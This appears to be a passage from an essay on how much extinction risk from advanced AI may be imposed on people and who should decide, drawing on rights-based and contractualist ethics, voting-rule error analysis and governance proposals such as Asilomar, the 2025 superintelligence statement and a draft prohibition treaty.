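Amodei argues in Anthropic's defense that it sets off a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says other companies then become much more interested in those practices. If safety attracts good researchers, it slows a company less, which has the same effect in the race model as a higher μ. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race toward superintelligence as well as one toward safer practices, and that even the best practices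 are far from adequate.

The same essay, published on 30 November, announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

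Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a much smaller figure for how much delaying the training run slows AI progress. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, uses a model of AI development to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic has not stopped its other research while the training run waits. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

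Two or three days is about a twentieth of six weeks, but the estimate does not measure everything the delay might achieve. Six weeks of work on security could prevent the theft of a dangerous model even if that model arrived almost on schedule. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had simply reached the point in its normal cycle when its computers would go to later stages of training. Another thought a fake pause would be too risky, because an employee would expose it.

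Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new leading model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic did this throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, AI would take over all AI research about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all office work about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

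Amodei calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, seek an international agreement to slow down, and resume only if China was determined to race regardless.

Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about how long safety research needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks the research will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If Lifland is right, even the most careful company would not have enough time to make its system safe before its rivals caught up, and the case for building first would be much weaker.

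## Whether people may be exposed to the risk without their consent

Even if the benefits of an AI system outweigh a 1% risk of extinction, a company may have no right to build it, because nearly all the lives at stake belong to other people. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) whether, if killing people violates their rights, an act that only might kill them does too, however small the chance.

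### Where a right against risk could stop

If exposing other people to any risk violated their rights, almost nothing would be permitted. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) gives the example of driving, which slightly raises the chance of death for everyone else in town. But a right that covered only certain death would protect no one. The legal scholar Barbara Fried points out that even someone who fires a gun at a person's head cannot be certain of killing them, because the gun might jam or be unloaded.

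An obvious compromise is to ignore risks below some limit. Nozick objected that people who believe in such rights think it wrong to steal even a penny or a pin. They set no minimum for harms that are certain, so they have no basis for setting a minimum probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* concludes that any limit would have to come from outside the theory of rights. Hansson reports that people who propose limits for lethal risks usually choose 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, and almost never more than 1 in 10,000. A 1% risk of extinction gives each person a 1% risk of death, which is a hundred times the highest of these limits. Nozick's objection therefore matters more for a particle collider, whose risk might fall near the limit, than for an AI system with a 1% risk of causing extinction.

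A limit on each person's risk also doesn't account for how many people face it. *Radiation Protection and Moral Theory* gives the example of a gunman who has vowed to kill one random Londoner. Each Londoner's risk is only one in several million, but the police should obviously stop him. An AI developer doesn't intend to kill anyone, and is more like someone who throws a brick off a roof without checking the street. But the example still shows that an act can be unacceptable even when the risk to each person is tiny.

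Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, proposes judging risks by what would normally happen as well as by probability. A fatal crash usually needs a special explanation, such as a drunk driver or failed brakes, so careful driving may respect other people's rights even though it occasionally kills. Applying this test to AI would not settle the dispute between the skeptics and the concerned researchers of 2023, because they disagreed about whether extinction or survival would need the special explanation.

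*Risky Killing* (Lazar, 2017) argues that killing an innocent person is a more serious wrong the more likely the act was to kill, because a riskier act shows less respect for the victim and leaves people less secure. On this view, if an AI system killed everyone, a developer who had put the risk at 10% would have done a greater wrong than one who had good reason to put it at one in a million.

### Paying people for the risk

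Many risks seem acceptable because whoever causes harm has to pay for it. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them, but their insurance pays the people they hit. McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, holds that people need others' consent to impose some risks on them but not other risks, and that they must at least sometimes compensate anyone they harm. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* examines when risky but beneficial activities, mainly routine ones like driving, can be justified to everyone they affect.

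No one could be compensated after extinction, so a developer would have to pay everyone beforehand. If each life is valued at the usual $10 million, the developer would owe each person $100,000 for a 1% risk, or $800 trillion in all, more than six years of the world's economic output. Because everyone is at risk, no outsider could provide the money. It would have to come from the wealth that AI created, so compensation would amount to sharing the benefits of AI widely.

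Paying people to bear a risk is also no substitute for getting their consent. If Häggström's taxi driver gives each passenger $100,000 and then jumps the bridge without asking, the passengers can still complain that they never agreed to the deal.

### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts by assuming that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, and then looks for what could override it. He thinks a larger total benefit is not enough. He imagines a gas leak in a factory, where the manager can either send in the only qualified repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbors a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 10 in the second. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send the repairman, because sending him might be unfair and infringe his rights.

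Requiring each risk to benefit the person who bears it would be too strict, since a stranger's driving doesn't benefit the people it endangers. But people can exchange risks, each accepting the danger from other people's cars in return for being allowed to drive. The exchange can also be indirect, as when someone lives beside a factory whose products they never use but uses products from another factory that pollutes someone else's neighborhood.

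Hansson's proposed rule allows a person to be exposed to a risk only within "an equitable social system for risk-taking" that benefits that person. He added "equitable" to rule out a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside that society.

A 1% risk would not by itself break this rule. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year, which amounts to a risk of about 1.1% per person over a 73-year lifetime, and most people think cars are worth that risk. Someone with 40 years left loses 0.4 years of expected life from a 1% risk of extinction, so an AI system that gave them five more months of life would leave them slightly better off. But whether the project works to their advantage also depends on the alternatives. A healthy 30-year-old who could get the same benefits from a safer system a few years later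 gains little from having them sooner, while a dying patient might gain decades of life.

The demand for fairness is harder to meet. Drivers endanger one another, but a few thousand AI developers would endanger eight billion people who pose no comparable danger to them. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson 2018) recommends sorting people by whether they bear the risk, benefit from it or make the decision, and then looking for troubling combinations of these roles. The developers do all three. A farmer in Niger bears the risk but has no part in the decision and no guarantee of benefiting. Governments could make this fairer by guaranteeing everyone a share of the benefits, but the farmer would still have no say in the decision.

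### Justifying the risk to each person

*Contractualism*, a moral theory developed mainly by T. M. Scanlon, holds that an act is right if it can be justified to every individual. It compares people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up, so no number of mild headaches can outweigh one death.

Contractualists disagree about how to apply this to risk. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) discusses an example from *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015). A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralyzed leg. Another gives each child, independently, a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death.

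Frick judges the choice *ex ante*, by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralyzed leg 8 and death 0, the second vaccine is worth 9.99 to each child and the first only 8. He therefore chooses the second, although about 1,000 children will probably die. Contractualists who judge *ex post* look at the complaints people will have once the outcome is known. With a million children, it is practically certain that at least one will die, and that child's complaint is stronger than a complaint about a paralyzed leg, so they choose the first vaccine.

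Rüger objects to Frick's approach with another example. A villain holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. You must let him shoot either at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants would survive with disfiguring injuries that lower the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualism implies that you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. The expected value of each hostage's life is then 9.62 if the villain shoots at that box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so on Frick's approach you let the person in the ordinary box die. Rüger cannot see why opaque glass should make any difference.

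This objection matters less for extinction, which has no hidden victim, because everyone would die. For the same reason, the two approaches nearly agree about the danger. A 0.1% risk to each child makes it practically certain that some child will die, but a 1% risk of extinction leaves a 99% chance that nobody dies from it. *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (Curran 2022) describes an ex post approach that discounts complaints by how unlikely it is that anyone will suffer the harm. Without that discount, a remote chance that a plane will crash on an islander could forbid a flight path. Once complaints are discounted this way, both approaches give each person a complaint against the AI system only 1% as strong as a complaint against certain death.

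Comparing complaints one at a time has a disturbing result. Suppose the system would cure one dying patient and do no other good. The patient's complaint against holding back is almost as strong as a complaint against certain death, while anyone else's complaint against going ahead is at most 1% as strong as that. Someone who compares complaints one at a time would therefore go ahead, even though the expected number of deaths is 80 million. In Curran's more realistic example, a philanthropist can either save ten dying patients almost for certain or pay for AI security research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of 100 million people. The research would save 50 lives on average, but someone who never adds up complaints would favor the ten patients.

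Contractualists could reply that a complaint against being killed is stronger than one against not being saved, though in the case of the single patient it would have to be about 99 times as strong. They could also add up complaints that are each about as serious as the largest one on the other side. That would let them set eight billion possible deaths against the patient's one, but they would be relying on numbers again. Fried (2015) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that many contractualist principles amount to adding up harms under another name, and that the rest would forbid all ordinary risky conduct. Adding up harms seems right for extinction, which is so bad largely because of how many people it would kill.

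### What people would agree to if someone asked

Some philosophers ask what people would accept under fair conditions instead of what they actually accept. John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of society without knowing who they would be. Hansson replies that philosophers have never agreed on how such people would deal with risk. People who maximized expected value would accept a 1% risk of extinction for a large enough benefit, while people who cared only about avoiding the worst outcome might refuse. If we assume that they all follow the same rule, that rule already determines whether they accept the risk, so their imaginary agreement adds nothing.

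People often guess wrong about what others would want. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or older. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. The people who would have decided for them underestimated how reluctant the patients were to give up time. Bostrom uses the study to argue that old people value longer life, but it also counts against deciding for people who can speak for themselves.

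One commenter on the version Bostrom posted online objected that calculations of healthy years leave out much of what people want, such as happy children, a world that does not end, or a world they can understand. Someone could reply that people are confused and that their true preferences favor an early launch. Häggström calls this paternalism. He does not object to all paternalism, only to the kind that risks everyone's death to give people longer lives they have not asked for.

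### Why a patient's consent does not carry over

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, informed consent came to dominate medicine during the twentieth century, replacing the idea that the doctor knows best. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments, made voluntary consent "absolutely essential" for research on people. Requiring consent works well in medicine because a patient who refuses an operation usually doesn't stop others from having one.

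Hansson (2006), in *Informed Consent Out of Context*, argued that attempts to extend informed consent to engineering and land use had failed because such projects affect people as a group. Häggström explains that giving each person a veto would in effect prohibit every project that affects many people. Hansson does not count anything weaker as informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Varelius (2008) discussed whether groups could give informed consent collectively, and Wong (2016) considered consent to geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate. Häggström thinks geoengineering is perhaps the closest comparison to superhuman AI, because it too could affect practically everyone.

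Häggström thinks AI companies need the public's democratic consent, though he does not want to give everyone a veto. In his view, that would take elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it. He adds that even successful AI would disrupt every part of the labor market, so the companies would need consent even if there were no risk of extinction. In 2026 he called for the agreement of "a solid majority of the world's population".

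If 60% of eight billion people agreed to the risk, the other 3.2 billion would still face it against their will. Collective consent may be enough to make the decision legitimate, but it is more like a government's authority to tax people who voted against the tax than like a patient's permission.

Using a chatbot does not count as consent to the creation of superintelligence. Refusing to use AI would not protect a person from extinction, so their choice to use it is weak evidence that they accept that risk.

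People can give informed consent to a risk even when experts disagree about its size. Patients can consent to an experimental treatment as long as the doctor tells them that its dangers are unknown. AI companies could likewise tell the public that estimates of the risk range from almost nothing to more than 50%. They would mislead people if they gave only the estimate that suited them.

### No way out, and no way to ask the unborn

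Overruling a minority is harder to justify when the risk is human extinction, because the people who lose the vote cannot escape the risk, and nobody can reverse the outcome if the majority turns out to be wrong. By contrast, people who object to a nearby factory can sometimes move away, and voters who regret a policy can elect a new government.

Future people cannot vote. Gunderson (2008) argues in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons* that talk of their consent, real or presumed, is confused, and that informed consent therefore gives no reason to restrict genetic changes that later generations would inherit. Extinction raises a further puzzle because these people would then never exist to have a complaint. Curran argues that even when later generations will exist, a theory that does not add up different people's complaints gives them only very weak claims, since we can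 rarely do more than slightly change any one future person's prospects.

Lara Buchak's view would suggest assuming that future people are cautious, but this may not protect them either. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, discusses the claim that this assumption weakens the case for preventing extinction. The value of future people's lives is a better basis for arguing that they should be protected than their consent.

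### People who die while others wait

Delay also leads to deaths among people who have not consented to it. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, and if superintelligence could prevent most of them, postponing it would leave many people to die. A healthy majority that voted for a long pause would impose that danger on the old and the sick, just as a company that launched superintelligence at once would impose the risk of extinction on everyone. If each person could veto whatever endangered them, both launching and waiting would be forbidden, so the lack of consent alone cannot settle which to choose.

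Suppose AI would immediately end all the deaths that now occur worldwide. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, as many as now occur in about 470 days. If deaths from delay were as bad as deaths caused by AI, it would be worth waiting up to about 470 days to remove the risk completely, but no longer.

Most people, however, think that killing someone is worse than failing to save them. A developer who waits fails to save people from disease, but one whose system causes human extinction kills everyone. If killing is ten times as bad, waiting up to 4,700 days, or almost 13 years, would be worthwhile. Utilitarians generally reject this distinction, and people who accept it disagree about how much weight it deserves.

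The distinction is less clear for a government that bans AI, because stopping a rescue differs from failing to carry one out. Someone who blocks an ambulance does more than let the patient die. But if the ambulance had a 1% chance of blowing up the city, the police would be protecting the other residents by stopping it, even though the patient might die. Separately, Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause could require a powerful control apparatus and move the world toward totalitarianism.

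The city example also shows a weakness in Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with risky surgery. A patient with heart disease may accept a dangerous operation because only the patient is at risk. If the operation might also kill everyone in the city, the patient's consent would not be enough. A dying person has a strong claim to other people's help, but that does not give them, or a company acting for them, the right to risk everyone else's lives.

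A serious enough emergency could still justify acting without consent. *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice* distinguishes infringing a right from violating it. Lightly striking someone infringes their right over their own body, but it may not violate that right if the blow is necessary and sufficient to save millions of lives. If an asteroid were certain to kill everyone next month, and only an AI system with a 1% risk of extinction could deflect it, the developers could launch the system without asking. Everyone would be far safer with it, and there would be no time to get everyone's consent.

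The case for launching AI to cure aging is weaker on both conditions. Launching now may not be necessary, because a safer system might bring the same cures later, though too late for some people. It may not be sufficient either, because the system might not find the cures. Doctors may treat an unconscious patient without consent partly because the patient cannot answer, but most of the people AI would endanger can answer. Asking them would lead to deaths only if it delayed the launch, and developers could begin asking years before they have a system ready.

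## Rules for deciding together: vetoes, votes and expert bodies

If developers or governments ask other people, they need a rule for turning the answers into a decision. Any rule can mistakenly let a harmful project through or block a good one. Requiring more votes in favor makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common.

### Five judges and two kinds of error

Suppose five judges decide whether a project may go ahead. Each is wrong 20% of the time, whether the project is harmful or good, and their mistakes are independent.

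| Votes needed | Harmful project passes | Good project passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (anyone can start it) | 67% | 99.97% |
| 2 | 26% | 99.3% |
| 3 (majority) | 5.8% | 94% |
| 4 | 0.67% | 74% |
| 5 (anyone can veto it) | 0.03% | 33% |

If any one member of a group can approve a risk alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If any one member can veto the risk, the most pessimistic member decides. A majority vote avoids both problems because it follows the middle opinion. In the simulations in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a majority vote among five actors came close to the best possible outcome.

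Those simulations treat a loss and a missed gain of the same size as equally bad. If approving a harmful project does much more damage than rejecting a good one, the group should require more votes. If a wrong approval does K times as much damage as a wrong rejection, the group should go ahead only if the odds that the project is good are greater than K to 1. Suppose half of all proposed projects are harmful. Each judge is right four times as often as wrong, so each vote in favor multiplies the odds that the project is good by four, and each vote against divides them by four. A 3–2 vote in favor gives odds of 4 to 1, a 4–1 vote 64 to 1, and a 5–0 vote 1,024 to 1.

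A majority is therefore enough when the two mistakes are equally bad. If K is 10, the project should need four of the five votes, and if K is 99, which corresponds to a risk tolerance of 1%, it should need all five. For someone with Compton's supposed limit of three in a million, K is about 333,000, and the project would need ten unanimous judges.

People who favor different rules may agree about K but disagree about how often such projects are harmful. If only one project in a hundred is harmful, the odds before anyone votes are 99 to 1 that a given project is not harmful. A simple majority is then the best rule even when K is 99.

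Requiring unanimity blocks fewer good projects when a group can vote again. If the judges reconsider twice with fresh evidence, the chance that a good project passes at least once rises from 33% to 70%, while the chance for a harmful one rises only from 0.03% to 0.1%.

### When the judges share a mistake

The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters judge independently and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. His theorem is the main mathematical argument for trusting votes on matters of fact, but it does not apply if the voters make the same mistakes.

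Suppose there is a 10% chance that all five judges rely on the same misleading safety test and are wrong together. Otherwise they err independently, and each is wrong 20% of the time overall. Under majority rule, they approve 11% of harmful projects, compared with 5.8% if all their errors were independent. Under a unanimity rule, they approve 10% instead of 0.03%, over 300 times as many. Adding judges who use the same test cannot bring either figure below 10%.

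A strong shared bias makes large groups decide worse than small ones. If optimism leads each judge to approve harmful projects 60% of the time, a panel of five voting by majority approves 68% of them, and a panel of 101 approves about 98%.

Adding a second panel that uses different methods can help more than enlarging the first. Suppose a project needs a majority in each of two panels, and each panel has an independent 10% chance of being misled. Together they approve 1.2% of harmful projects but still approve 79% of good ones. Kent's proposal that one team should argue for a collider's safety and another against it has a similar advantage, provided the second team does not borrow the first team's assumptions.

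### Unanimous votes for incompatible reasons

The five judges disagreed only about the facts, but in a dispute about extinction people also differ in how they value the possible outcomes. A group could pool its members' probabilities, average the values they place on each outcome, and choose the option with the highest expected value. In 1979 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved that, under mild conditions, any procedure that combines probabilities and values separately in this way will sometimes go against a preference that all members share, unless it follows one member.

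Suppose Ruth and Sam must decide whether to allow an AI system. Both put the risk of extinction at 5%. Ruth wants a cure for aging and expects the system to provide one. Sam wants wealth and expects the system to provide that instead.

| | Extinction | Cure for aging | Great wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's probability | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Sam's probability | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Value to Ruth | −100 | 8 | 0 |
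| Value to Sam | −100 | 0 | 8 |

For each of them, the expected value of going ahead is

0.90 × 8 − 0.05 × 100 = 2.2,

so both vote in favor. But if they average their probabilities, each benefit has a 47.5% chance, and the expected value for each person becomes

0.475 × 8 − 0.05 × 100 = −1.2.

The procedure therefore rejects a project that both of them want.

The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*. Ruth and Sam agree only because each expects a benefit that the other thinks unlikely. Whichever benefit arrives, only one of them will value it. Together they can expect to gain 7.6 (0.95 × 8) and lose 10 (0.05 × 200), a net loss of 2.4.

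Mongin showed in 1995 that combining probabilities and values in one step does not solve the problem. If the members differ enough in both, a group that wants consistent probabilities and values and always respects unanimity must adopt one member's preferences. If everyone has the same probabilities or the same values, the group can average whichever still differs.

Economists call respect for unanimous preferences the *Pareto principle*. Mongin argued that the principle is much less compelling when people agree for incompatible reasons. A group loses little by setting it aside in such cases, but to recognize them, the group has to ask its members for their reasons as well as their votes.

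Voting on the reasons for a decision can produce its own contradiction. Suppose three officials ask whether the risk is below 1% and whether the benefit would justify a 1% risk. One official answers yes to both questions, another only to the first, and the third only to the second. Each question gets a majority of yes votes, yet two of the three officials oppose the project because each answered no to one question. The officials therefore need to decide beforehand whether to vote on the reasons or on the project.

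### Who should have a vote

The people able to start a project are usually easy to identify, and a majority vote among them would remove the bias toward action. But Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg point out that this vote would exclude some people who lack the means only because they once judged the project a bad idea. Suppose ten companies consider building a dangerous AI system, and six decide against it and never hire the engineers. If the other four vote three to one in favor, the project passes even though seven of the ten companies oppose it.

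The three philosophers also give a reason to exclude someone who could act from the vote. Suppose four of five nations agree to vote on a plan to cool the planet and to abide by the result. The fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. Counting its vote would let it influence the others' decision without giving up any freedom of its own. Excluding it gives nations a reason to agree to abide by the result.

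Another option is to let only competent people vote. Five judges who are each wrong 20% of the time are as reliable under majority rule as about 245 people who are each wrong 45% of the time. A large public can therefore match a small expert panel, but only if its members judge independently, which they don't do when they get their information from the same few news reports.

The case for including everyone affected is mainly moral. If two of three actors want to start a project, a majority vote among the three approves it, even if almost all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it. A project that might cause human extinction affects everyone alive.

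In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that a narrow group's values dominate the study of existential risk. They describe a "techno-utopian approach" that combines the beliefs that people could become something better than human, that we should maximize total well-being, and that the far future often matters more than the present. As evidence that few people hold these beliefs, they cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% of respondents were men. Cremer and Kemp add that billionaires fund much of the field and that most of its researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area.

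We can learn little about the general public from these surveys, because one covered philosophers and the other covered members of a transhumanist association. But the field's values can strongly affect how much risk seems acceptable. Under an influential definition by Bostrom, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches technological maturity, even if people live well and fairly for a billion years. Suppose someone thinks never reaching maturity is as bad as extinction, and must choose between launching AI now and never having it. They have nothing to lose by launching, so they should accept any risk short of certain extinction. Someone who would be content with the billion years should accept much less risk. In practice, many people who give great weight to the future favor delay, because a technology that arrives late can still secure that future.

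Cremer and Kemp accept that most people probably want to avoid extinction. Their criticism therefore applies more strongly to the field's judgments about which risks are worth taking than to its interest in preventing extinction. They want citizens' assemblies to debate these judgments and ordinary people to approve any resulting policies.

They also argue that democratic groups make better decisions, relying partly on a result by Lu Hong and Scott Page that a diverse group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the best individuals. The mathematician Abigail Thompson has disputed that the result supports such conclusions about real groups. It is enough to make the more modest argument that people with different backgrounds are less likely to share the same mistake.

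Cremer and Kemp expect voters to be cautious, since voters would be among the dead in a global catastrophe. They mention that many observers think the public is too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified organisms. An electorate that cautious would stop more harmful projects but also more good ones.

A government could ask experts how large the risk is and let the public decide whether to accept it. This separates probabilities from values, as in the procedures that Hylland and Zeckhauser studied, so it could sometimes produce a decision that every member of the public opposes. That may be an advantage if people agree only because they are mistaken about the danger. But the experts would first have to give the public a usable estimate, and for AI their estimates still differ by orders of magnitude.

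### From scientists' agreements to international rules

People have tried or proposed several ways of making such decisions together. The table compares five of them.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Test for going ahead | Whether a dissenter is bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium and Asilomar conference, 1974–75 | Scientists, by consensus | Precautions that match the danger of each experiment | Only morally at first, later by the terms of US research grants |
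| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Scientists and the public, with nobody appointed to judge their views | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support | Not by the statement, but by the prohibition it demands |
| Draft treaty on superintelligence, 2025 | The US and Chinese governments, perhaps joined by others | Development can proceed without catastrophic risk | Yes, and the coalition would put pressure on states that stay out |
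| White House Accord, September 2026 | Each AI company | The company's own safety controls, checked by an auditor | No |
| Manchester Compact, proposed November 2026 | Governments, through the G20 | Human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit | Not unless governments adopt binding rules |

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into a type of bacteria that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumors in hamsters, and colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to hold off on the most worrying kinds of recombinant DNA work.

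The moratorium held until February 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar in California and broadly agreed on guidelines. They matched the precautions to the danger, from ordinary laboratory practice for the safest experiments to sealed facilities and weakened bacteria for riskier ones. They decided that researchers should not yet do the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued rules based on this approach and made them a condition of its grants. Companies that used their own money followed the rules voluntarily.

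Most of the people at Asilomar were scientists, and many wanted to resume the research they were judging. Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave the public a role. In 1976, the city temporarily halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of residents from outside the field to examine them. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the work continue with extra safeguards. The case shows that lay people who have time to study a risky technology do not always reject it.

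Scientists later found the dangers much smaller than they had feared, and regulators relaxed the rules, which shows that a temporary halt need not become permanent. This outcome does not prove that the level of caution chosen at Asilomar was right, since nobody knew in 1975 how things would turn out.

Conditions for the pause were unusually favorable. Relatively few laboratories could do the work, one agency funded much of it, and the pause lasted only about seven months. Scientists who waited risked losing credit for a discovery, but they had no investors expecting a return on a trillion-dollar company.

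### Scientific consensus and public support

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and kept under control, and there was "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories ranging from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to the broadcaster Steve Bannon. Frank Wilczek, who had helped judge the safety of the RHIC collider in 1999, also signed.

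The signatories do not all agree on whether they called for a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also treated it as a ban.

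Requiring approval from two groups reduces the risk of approving a harmful project. If scientists and the public each approved 5.8% of harmful projects and 94% of good ones, and their errors were independent, both would approve only 0.3% of harmful projects and 89% of good ones. The real gain would be smaller, because the public would learn about a project's safety largely from scientists.

A broad consensus is also a much stricter test than a majority. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 41% to 51% put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. If that many remained worried, nobody could reasonably claim a consensus on safety, so the test gives a large pessimistic minority something close to a veto. A single dissenter could not block the project, but the statement leaves open how many could.

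The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that the demand was unworkable. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that Ball could not see how existing research would continue under an "until proven safe" rule, and that he thought a worldwide prohibition would require a global body with dangerous powers. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people had rightly called for a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball answered that child labor was much easier to restrict.

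Tegmark's comparison shows that people can reasonably agree on a goal before they have a law, but it does not provide a test for lifting the prohibition. Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, thinks nobody can ever prove a superintelligence safe, so the standard has to be an acceptably low risk. That makes the first condition partly a question of values, because scientists could all agree that the risk was 1% and still disagree about whether to call that safe.

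The signatories' reasons also differ. The text that introduces the statement mentions unemployment, lost freedoms, national security and extinction. Someone who signed only because they feared unemployment might withdraw their support if governments guaranteed everyone an income, even if the risk of extinction stayed the same. A broad coalition can make a prohibition possible, but the number of signatures does not show how many people think extinction is likely.

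### What opinion polls can show

In a US poll that the institute released with the statement, 64% of respondents said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Hardin also reports that 73% wanted strong regulation of AI and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The other 95% include everyone who did not choose unregulated development, and a person can want regulation without wanting to end the race, so the poll does not fully support Tegmark's conclusion that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence".

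The poll is good evidence that unregulated development lacked strong public support in the United States in 2025. It is weak evidence of how much risk people would accept. Someone who wants scientists to agree that a system is safe might accept a risk of one in a million but not one of 1%, and the question does not distinguish between those risks. It also does not mention the people who would die of diseases during a delay. A more useful poll would describe a benefit, a delay and a probability of extinction, and would vary all three.

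Even then, the wording could change the answers greatly. College graduates put the risk of extinction at 5% in one format and 1 in 30 million in another. Opinions can also change quickly, as they did among people new to the subject at the Harvard talk in March 2026. A single poll on an unfamiliar question may therefore record first impressions that people would revise after discussion.

Cremer and Kemp therefore want to add assemblies in which citizens hear evidence and debate it before giving an opinion. They report that people who deliberate often become more concerned and more willing to act, and that citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended far-reaching policies. An assembly gives better-informed answers than a poll, but it includes far fewer people, and whoever selects its experts and reading material can influence the result.

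A national poll cannot show that the world consents. The 64% represents about 220 million Americans, less than 3% of humanity. Häggström asked that a solid majority of the world's population agree. Establishing that would require surveys or votes in many countries, including some where people cannot safely criticize their government's policy.

### A treaty between the leading powers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out how a prohibition could work. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about four times as many operations. Anyone with more than 16 leading AI chips, worth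 about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because these could make small runs dangerous.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and other states with influence over AI development might join later. The council would stay small because a few governments can change the rules faster than many, which matters if a new training method makes the limits too loose.

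This gives the decision mainly to those able to act. The two countries have about a fifth of the world's population, and the Chinese government does not face competitive elections. Other countries could join the treaty, but the coalition would impose sanctions and visa bans on those that refused, and would disrupt attempts to build superintelligence if necessary. A dissenting state would therefore have to obey a rule it had never accepted. The reason given in the draft is that a halt works only if it covers every country. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

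The draft would keep the halt in place until superintelligence can be developed safely, possibly for decades. The voting rule for ending the halt would matter a great deal. Suppose the two governments judge independently and each is wrong 20% of the time. If both had to agree, they would resume development in 4% of cases where resuming would be harmful and 64% of cases where it would be good. If either could resume alone, those figures would rise to 36% and 96%. But two governments that expect to benefit most from AI may share a bias toward ending the halt, and then requiring both to agree would protect other countries less than these figures suggest.

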